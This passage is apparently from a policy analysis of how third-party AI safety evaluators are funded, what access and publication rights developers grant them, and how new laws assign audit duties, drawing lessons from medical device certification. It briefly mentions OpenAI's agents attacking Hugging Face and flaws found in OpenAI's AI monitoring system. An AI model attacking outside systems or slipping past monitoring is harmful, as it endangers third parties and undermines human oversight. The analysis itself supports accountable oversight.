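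Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but the regulation makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. A manufacturer can't ask two certifiers to assess the same device at once. If it withdraws an application before the decision, the certifier has to tell all the others. Under a similar rule for AI, evaluators would learn when a developer had abandoned an earlier evaluation, and the rule would cost very little.

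### A mandate that arrived before the certifiers

Roughly 80 organisations certified medical devices in the EU in the early 2010s. Some left the market as supervision tightened, and the rest had to wait for authorisation under a new regulation. Only 18 had received it by the end of 2020, according to Team-NB (2026), the certifiers' trade association. Meanwhile, demand was rising because manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale, and the regulation also covered some products that hadn't needed a certifier before.

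In *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (November 2022), McCarty reported that more than 17,000 old medical device certificates would expire by the end of 2024. Certifiers had issued only 1,990 new ones by October 2022, according to *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys certifiers for the European Commission. They had issued about 1,500 of those in the previous 13 months. At that rate, replacing 17,000 certificates would have taken about 12 years.

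The EU responded in March 2023 with Regulation 2023/607, which postponed the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a certifier by May 2024 and sign a contract by that September. This condition seems to have prompted manufacturers to apply, as applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024, the largest increase from one survey to the next.

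The table combines the institute's figures with Team-NB's count of certifiers.

| Year to October | Certifiers at the end of the year | New applications | New certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | 9,726 | 3,609 |
| 2024 | 50 | 10,191 | 4,898 |
| 2025 | 52 | 5,070 | 7,010 |

The difference between the last two columns is only a rough measure of the queue, because applications include changes to existing certificates, one application can lead to several certificates, and a few certifiers changed how they count. Still, applications far outnumbered certificates until 2025, when certifiers started to catch up.

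Between 2023 and 2025, the number of certifiers grew by about a quarter while their combined yearly output almost doubled, so most of the extra volume must have come from more work per certifier. A simple count of certifiers can also mislead because their output varies widely. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that, of 41 certifiers, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

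Device certification still takes so long that an AI model could be obsolete by the end of it. In early 2026, 62% of certifiers that had approved a manufacturer's quality system usually took 13 to 18 months to do so after signing the contract. When they also had to assess the product itself, 41% usually took more than 18 months.

Manufacturers contributed to the delays in device certification, as did a shortage of certifiers. Only 14 of 52 certifiers told the Austrian institute that more than half of the applications they received were complete. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, the manufacturer accounted for 58% of the time and the certifier for 42%. At that split, an 18-month process would still have taken more than ten months if the certifier had done its part instantly. AI developers could likewise shorten evaluations by preparing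 documents and arranging access before the evaluator starts.

Certifiers said they refused 156 applications because their authorisation didn't cover the device, and only 30 because they lacked staff or other resources. These figures leave out manufacturers that asked informally and never applied. Gaps in coverage matter for AI too, because a long list of approved evaluators may include very few who can test for a particular danger.

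The delays and complexity may also have reduced the choice of devices. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission that found more than half of medical device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Some of the discontinued products may have been unprofitable or unsafe, so the figure doesn't measure the harm to patients.

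Certifiers have to publish their standard fees, but the regulation doesn't cap them. Small manufacturers struggle most with the costs, and a proposed reform would require certifiers to give them a large discount. Team-NB objects that half of the small manufacturers selling in the EU are based elsewhere. A bigger problem is that a compulsory discount makes small clients less profitable, so a busy certifier has a reason to serve them last. A government that wants small AI developers to get evaluations at a lower price would do better to pay the evaluator the difference.

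### From shortage to layoffs

Team-NB's members had about 3,630 staff qualified to assess devices at the end of 2024, up from about 2,280 in 2021, although some of the growth came from new members joining the survey. In 2025, the number of these staff fell by 8%, the first decline in more than a decade, and the number of outside contractors fell by 21%.

Applications had slowed because manufacturers were waiting to see how the rules would change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform, including an end to the five-year limit on certificates. EU lawmakers had not voted on it when Team-NB published its survey in May 2026. Team-NB reported that its members had "too many resources" and warned that some might close. As a lobby group, it has an interest in denying that certifiers were ever the bottleneck, but the layoffs are hard to explain if certifiers still had plenty of paid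 work.

The extra time probably kept many devices on the market. But the EU's postponement of its deadline also made certification less urgent for manufacturers, and the prospect of easier rules encouraged them to wait. Certifiers that had hired for the original mandate bore the cost and have laid off staff. They can't quickly replace them, because training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, according to Team-NB.

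A government that requires AI evaluations could face the same sequence of shortage, postponement and layoffs. It could start with the few developers whose models pose the greatest danger and extend the requirement as evaluators train more staff. If it has to postpone a deadline, it could still require developers to sign a contract and pay a deposit by the original date. Retainers or purchase guarantees would protect evaluators that had already hired staff.

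### When more assessors help

New entrants had very different effects in vehicle testing and device certification. Many drivers in New York could already get their vehicles tested within a few streets, so another station mostly gave them another chance to pass. But device manufacturers were waiting more than a year for certificates, so each new certifier with qualified staff could increase the amount of certification work done.

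The surveys of certifiers don't show whether the newcomers are more lenient, because they count certificates without checking whether they were correct. The risk of leniency was probably low while every certifier had a queue, because one that lost a client could easily find another. It should be higher now that certifiers are short of work and manufacturers still choose among them. Most certifiers are also small and may find it hard to turn down a valuable client.

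Factory audits suggest a way to gain volume without this risk, which is to have the brand, rather than the factory, choose the auditor. A new auditing firm then has to win over the brand. This helps only if the brand wants to know about problems and not just show its customers a clean report.

If the law required developers to obtain AI evaluations, qualified evaluators would be scarce at first. They could be strict without losing business, but developers would have to wait. High fees would then attract new evaluators, and if developers could choose among them, evaluators would compete for their business and could become more lenient. Taking that choice away from developers would be easier at the start than after an industry had grown up around it.

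## What AI evaluators have been paid, and on what terms

AI developers and evaluators rarely publish their fees, whereas researchers could find out what factory audits cost in Gujarat and what emissions tests cost in New York. Much of what a developer gives an evaluator also isn't money. More is known about who pays for the evaluator's staff and what the developer supplies.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays for the evaluator's staff | Known support from the developer |
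|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Hardware, office space, employee-like access |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic, amount undisclosed | More limited access so far |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Access for a narrow review of one chapter of a risk report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Computing, devices, workspace, access to a few models |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, under its general policy | Access to records of one large training run |
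| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Computing, tools, selected models and data |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Access to internal models and systems |

If an experienced evaluator costs roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads, the six METR employees at Anthropic cost METR's donors $1.8 million a year. Apollo's team of six costs whoever is paying for it $600,000 over its four months at OpenAI. These amounts are large for a nonprofit but tiny for companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars.

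### METR's work without a fee

METR's best-known early work was a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, when METR was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI let METR test several early versions but not the released version, and did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). METR later said that this test and a similar one of Anthropic's Claude were informal pilots, not audits. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Developers also gave it computing credits for research on evaluation.

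METR now accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models, including when it reviews a developer's own risk assessment. But companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which METR says it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Tokens used for METR's own research are closer to a reward than tokens needed to test a model, so a reader would need to know how many METR uses for each purpose and whether the developer can withdraw them.

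Some critics question METR's independence for other reasons. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objects to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't rule out money from investors or ordinary employees. An investor's interests can matter, as Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested. But those shareholders owned part of Moody's, whereas METR's donors don't own it and can only stop giving. METR could reduce the concern by disclosing which of its donors hold large stakes in a developer.

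METR also took no payment for investigating OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, CNBC reported. Its main problem was time. Money could have paid for more investigators, but only OpenAI could have extended their six days on site. They had so much material to get through in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

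Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to consider whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. METR takes no fees, so its equivalent risk is losing access to the next unreleased model.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work, but the contract barred Epoch from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. OpenAI said in that announcement that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for the work, or that it could see most of the problems and solutions.

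Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's sponsorship. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI to check models' scores independently. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors at the start about any industry sponsor and the sponsor's access to the data. Neither side disclosed how much OpenAI paid.

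The funding did not stop Epoch from publishing a less flattering result. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's figure may still have been right, because OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems. But readers could compare the two results only because Epoch could run the test itself and publish the score.

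OpenAI paid Epoch to write problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, not to judge whether a model was safe, but the same terms would cause the same trouble in a safety evaluation. If a secrecy clause covers the payment, readers can't take it into account, and outsiders can't easily check a verbal promise not to train on the answers. An evaluator could insist on naming its funder from the start and keeping part of the test private.

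### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture announced that a team led by Accenture's Faculty unit would work inside Anthropic. The team will look for ways to make models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the task is important and urgent.

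Accenture's fee for the evaluation is not public. In a joint press release, Accenture and Anthropic said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. AFP reported that this money was for the evaluation effort, but the release did not limit it to that, and it included a standard warning that expectations are not promises. The $1 billion therefore can't be used as the price of the evaluation, especially since Accenture expects to invest as much as Anthropic, its client.

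Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. That is far below the usual 10% and 15% limits, but so was Enron's share of Arthur Andersen's revenue. The share of Faculty's income that comes from Anthropic would be more informative than the share of Accenture's.

$200 million a year would employ more than 600 evaluators at $300,000 each, which is probably more than the whole specialised workforce. To spend that much soon, a developer would have to retrain people from other fields or compete with other buyers for the same specialists.

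Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and training in Claude for about 30,000 Accenture professionals. Szkutak (2025) reports in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* that Accenture confirmed a three-year term but declined to discuss the deal's finances. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI the week before, according to LexisNexis' *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption*.

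Selling Claude could give Accenture reasons both to hide Claude's problems and to report them. A damning report would make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's customers. But Accenture has about 9,000 clients, and those that installed Claude on its advice might leave if it had hidden a serious danger. Losing them would cost Accenture more in total than the lost sales, but it would happen only if somebody exposed the danger, whereas a damning report would hurt sales at once. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by hiring a firm that doesn't sell its products, although few such firms have Faculty's experience of testing frontier models.

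Anthropic says it prefers pooled or government funding in the long term, but it hasn't said when that should take over, and temporary arrangements like the current one can last. American credit rating agencies kept their issuer-pays model after Congress told the regulator to study an alternative. Anthropic could set a date after which it will pay the same amount into a fund it doesn't control, even if no other developer has joined by then.

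### One supplier for several developers

Developers also share evaluators. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent organisations that had tested its models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used Pattern Labs, which is now called Irregular and specialises in testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular is a for-profit company, so developers presumably pay it, but the fees are not public.

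A shared supplier spreads the cost of building difficult tests and makes it easier to compare models, but a flaw in one of its tests affects every developer that uses it. If each supplier has a 5% chance of building a seriously flawed test, three developers that rely on the same test have a 5% chance of all getting a wrong result. If they use separate suppliers whose mistakes are independent, that chance is one in 8,000. The average number of wrong results is the same in both cases, but a flawed test is more likely to stand out when the suppliers are separate.

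Some flaws in a test can also do damage outside it. A misconfigured cybersecurity exercise might leave a model connected to real computers when everyone believes it is attacking simulated ones. A supplier that reuses its set-up could repeat the mistake at every client. An independent inspection before the set-up is first used would protect all the clients, so they have good reason to share the cost.

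If a supplier earned all its income from three clients in equal shares, each would provide a third of it, well over the 15% limit. But developers that can't find the same skills elsewhere would also have trouble replacing the supplier. How this mutual dependence affects Irregular's reports is unknown.

### What Anthropic lets evaluators see and publish

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate" (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), so the parties have to negotiate access.

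What evaluators can publish has been one of the hardest terms to settle. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. Evaluators may be unable to explain a risk without the information that a company most wants to protect. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them, and then described three levels of access.

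| Anthropic's level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | For narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much like the middle level | METR |

METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, though it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

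SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic controls whether the new review is published, so an unfavorable one could be withheld, as some antidepressant trials were.

Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Waiting could be sensible, since a developer may want to see how an evaluator handles sensitive material first. But if Anthropic decides after reading the findings, the prospect of better terms could work like a contingent fee, giving SecureBio a reason to make a good impression even without an explicit offer. Anthropic could avoid this by stating its conditions in advance, such as handling data securely and meeting deadlines, and letting someone else judge whether SecureBio had met them.

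METR planned to use its own money for the work at Anthropic. Anthropic was also talking to other nonprofits that intended to do the same, according to CNBC, but it is unclear whether SecureBio was one of them.

### Who pays OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The four agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

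Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR's policy rules out payment for its two planned assessments as well.

Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, clients pay it "fair market value". Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, and it refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a client can't work on that client's evaluation. These rules prevent some disguised rewards, but with so few buyers and evaluators, there is no going rate to show whether a fee is fair. Apollo would help readers more by publishing its daily rate. OpenAI has agreed to provide the computing and tools for Apollo's pilot, but it is unclear whether OpenAI also pays a fee.

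Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The prospect of being bought can matter more to an evaluator than any fee. If pleasing OpenAI raised the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, that would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its owners have other priorities, but they could still accept a later offer. A contract for an independent evaluation could bar the developer from buying the evaluator for a few years after the work ends. That restriction matters less for Goodfire's present job, because OpenAI has its own reasons to want accurate advice about training.

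### What the assessors can see

OpenAI controls much of the evidence that its assessors will use. Transluce will see a small number of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and the models' raw reasoning. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

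Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because almost any internal document contains something a company could call intellectual property.

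Evaluators can get round this problem by talking to employees, who can tell them which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without authorisation approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

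Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators even when the rules allow it. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will probably tell evaluators less. A contract could protect staff by letting them talk to evaluators privately and forbidding the company from punishing them for it.

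### Redactions and attestations

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on how models behave in tests and inside the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers may get a warning without its supporting evidence and have to trust Apollo's judgement.

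Under an additional rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation"). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement is more informative if OpenAI rarely refuses to confirm harmless ones. Suppose that one statement in ten is damaging, and that a developer refuses to confirm 80% of damaging statements and 20% of harmless ones. A refusal then raises the chance that the statement is damaging from 10% to about 31%. If the developer refused to confirm only 5% of harmless statements, the chance would rise to 64%. Refusing often for ordinary legal reasons therefore makes a developer's refusals less informative. They would be more informative if the developer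 had to give a reason for each one and a neutral person could check it.

Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can ask the committee to settle disputes. The committee could act on a warning that the public never sees, but it belongs to the organisation under evaluation, so it can't fully replace an outside arbiter.

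OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is one of seven principles listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, but it should have a fixed end so that a slow repair can't keep an unfavorable report private indefinitely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for such delays, and for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

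### Apollo's dispute over scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

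The published plan supports Apollo's position, because it covered training, testing and internal use. But OpenAI had divided the work into two stages and described the access for the first, so it may have meant the rest to come later. The agreement limited access to agreed claims and to specific models and periods, which left a lot of room for disagreement.

This is close to the hold-up problem, because walking away would have wasted months of Apollo's preparation. Apollo had some leverage because its right to explain the limits of its work let it complain in public without breaking the agreement. A signed list of the models, records and staff it could use, agreed before the team started, would have protected it better.

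### METR on four sets of terms

METR's right to publish has changed greatly since its test of GPT-4.

| METR's work | What it could publish |
|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4, 2023 | It had no right to disclose its findings |
| Review of several developers, early 2026 | A public report, with non-public information only if the developer approved |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI had redacted |
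| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its findings, subject to redactions that it can publicly dispute |

For the review in early 2026, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only the summary. The two researchers always had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the flaws they found in its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

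All of METR's known support from developers was in kind, so changes in who paid it can't explain why it gained more freedom to publish. Public pressure after the Hugging Face attack and METR's growing reputation are more likely reasons. The terms didn't improve at every step. METR had less freedom in the summer of 2026 than it has at Anthropic, and perhaps less than it had that spring. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still has to negotiate its right to publish each time.

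No evaluator in these cases has done similar work both with and without a developer's money. The closest comparison is between Apollo and Transluce. Both are studying alignment at OpenAI over much the same period, and Transluce is unpaid. But their tasks, access and publication rules differ, and it isn't clear that OpenAI is paying Apollo. If Apollo's report were less critical than Transluce's, any of these differences could be the reason.

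## Laws and proposals that would change who pays

So far, evaluators have had to negotiate their fees, access and publication rights with each developer. A law can settle some of these terms in advance. Illinois is the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor, California has set rules for people who sell AI audits, and a bill in Congress would do both. Under all three, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Other proposals would have a common fund, insurers, customers or governments pay instead.

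| Text | Who has to buy | If no qualified evaluator is available |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The start date stays the same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Large developers, every year | The start date stays the same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), verification | Very large developers, continuously | The duty starts a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets a licence |
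| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | Nothing happens |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it, for their riskiest models | The developer can go ahead but has to allow for the added uncertainty |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody, though six companies made a pledge | Nothing happens |

### Illinois creates buyers and California regulates sellers

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. The audit requirement begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws for frontier developers but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

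The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure that it does. This is a different job from finding out what a model can do. A developer could get a clean report for following its own safety plan even if the plan overlooked a danger. More organisations could do this audit than could test models, including accounting and consulting firms that hire a few AI specialists to meet the law's requirement for technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

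California passed two laws in September 2026. The first requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which anyone selling or carrying out the audits it covers must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The second creates a special status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and the state must write the criteria by January 2028. Developers don't have to hire these organizations, according to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

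Under an early version of SB 813, if somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This rule would probably have increased demand for certification, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, because a certificate would have been valuable however carelessly the certifier had worked. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

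The register's fees could make it harder for small evaluators to enter the market. The responsible agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law isn't limited to frontier models, so there may be far more registrants and much lower fees. California could also charge in proportion to an auditor's income.

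### What Europe does when the search fails

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. If a signatory looks for evaluators and can't find any, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the missing evaluation when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

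This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But a developer could make its own search fail by offering a low fee and only four days of testing, then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. The European AI Office could ask signatories to publish the terms they offered, so that outsiders could see whether the search was serious.

The White House accord of September 2026 needs no exception because it does not bind its six signatories. It could still increase demand for evaluators sooner than the laws will, since the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. If all six companies keep their pledge at once, they will compete for the same few evaluators with no common rules on payment.

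### The federal bill's two audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four colleagues. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It classes a developer as large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development, and as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. All large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The very large ones would also have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are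 good enough, and report at least every six months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "good enough" as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard. The emissions tests in California and New York showed that assessors use their discretion to please clients who can go elsewhere. Developers could also go elsewhere under the bill, which would let them change verifiers after an unwelcome report.

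Several of the bill's provisions would limit the damage. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad. The Under Secretary could also order a back-check, which is another assessment to reproduce earlier findings. However, the bill doesn't set a minimum number of back-checks or require a different verifier to do them.

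The harshest penalty for a verifier is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it after finding that a model the verifier had approved lacked acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems. In the earlier formula, an evaluator has nothing to fear from exposure if its other clients don't care about the false report. Revocation solves that problem because a verifier without a licence loses all of its regulated clients, whether or not they care.

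Revocation is less of a threat when there are few verifiers. If only two have licences, the Under Secretary might avoid making the finding that requires revocation, much as prosecutors avoided putting KPMG on trial. The bill also lets the Under Secretary write rules for milder corrective action, and those rules would probably matter more than revocation in the first few years.

Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But as long as developers choose their verifiers, competition could also make verifiers more lenient, as in older markets. Congress could reduce this risk by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers or by giving each verifier a single fixed term. Either change would fit the bill's licensing system.

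Licensed verifiers would also be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This immunity should attract organisations that couldn't survive a billion-dollar judgment. But it also takes away damages as a reason to be careful, so keeping verifiers careful depends more on how willing the Under Secretary is to order back-checks and revoke licences.

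If Congress passes the bill as written, it would replace much of what the states have done. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override. The federal compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law. If it became law in mid-2027, it could cancel the Illinois audits due in January 2028 and leave developers without a compulsory audit until mid-2028.

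### What a ban on results-based pay leaves out

Legislators agree most on banning contingent fees. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other apart from payment for the audit, and that payment can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. There are similar bans in California's SB 813, the federal bill's rules for compliance audits, and the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, which also requires disclosure. The federal bill doesn't repeat the ban for licensed verifiers, whose job is more sensitive, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest.

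These bans are worthwhile and easy to obey. They stop a developer from offering $100,000 for a clean report and $50,000 for a critical one, but not from paying $100,000 either way and rehiring the evaluator only after a clean report. In the earlier examples, the prospect of being rehired was what made lying profitable.

A ban on pay that depends on an evaluation's result could also rule out some useful contracts. It would clearly cover Becker and Stigler's bonus for each confirmed flaw. Other contracts tie pay to accuracy, through a bonus like the one in Gujarat or a holdback that the evaluator forfeits if a back-check discredits its report. A cautious lawyer might still advise against both, because the evaluator's pay would depend partly on what it had written. Legislators could remove the doubt by expressly allowing pay to depend on an independent check of accuracy, as long as the developer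 doesn't control the check.

SB 813 lets verifiers accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, but frontier AI evaluation has no going rate. California could instead compare fees with the evaluator's costs, using published daily rates for different kinds of specialist.

"Financial interest" is similarly vague and isn't among the 22 terms the federal bill defines. Owning shares in a developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether free computing credits or a joint sales business, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would. The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter and clearer, since it excludes any evaluator with other significant business in the frontier AI industry. That would make reports easier to trust but leave fewer people to write them. California, by contrast, exempted licensed accountants from some of AB 1405's independence rules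 under certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has such rules.

The rules on changing jobs involve the same trade-off. AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would also have barred the auditor from working there for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. A waiting period weakens the temptation to impress a future employer, but people who hope to work at a developer one day may then avoid evaluation work. An evaluator could pay departing staff during the waiting period, which would cost perhaps $300,000 for each experienced person.

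### Where demand could outrun supply

Illinois gives auditors about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits. Training a new assessor of medical devices takes 12 to 18 months, so an auditing firm that waited until 2027 to start hiring could be too late.

A common start date also makes the shortage worse than it would be if the year's work were spread out. If ten developers each need an audit that takes six people six months, and all ten start in January, they need 60 people at once, more than METR's whole staff. From July, those people would have no audits to work on. If five developers started in January and five in July, 30 people could do the same work. Illinois could give each developer its own start month at no cost.

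The federal compliance audit has the same problem and a stronger penalty. A developer would have to hire its auditor by the date it first had to publish its safety framework, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The earlier example, in which a sole evaluator could charge almost $30 million for a routine job, used $1 million as the daily cost of delay. A court might be lenient with a developer that had tried to find an auditor, but the bill doesn't require leniency.

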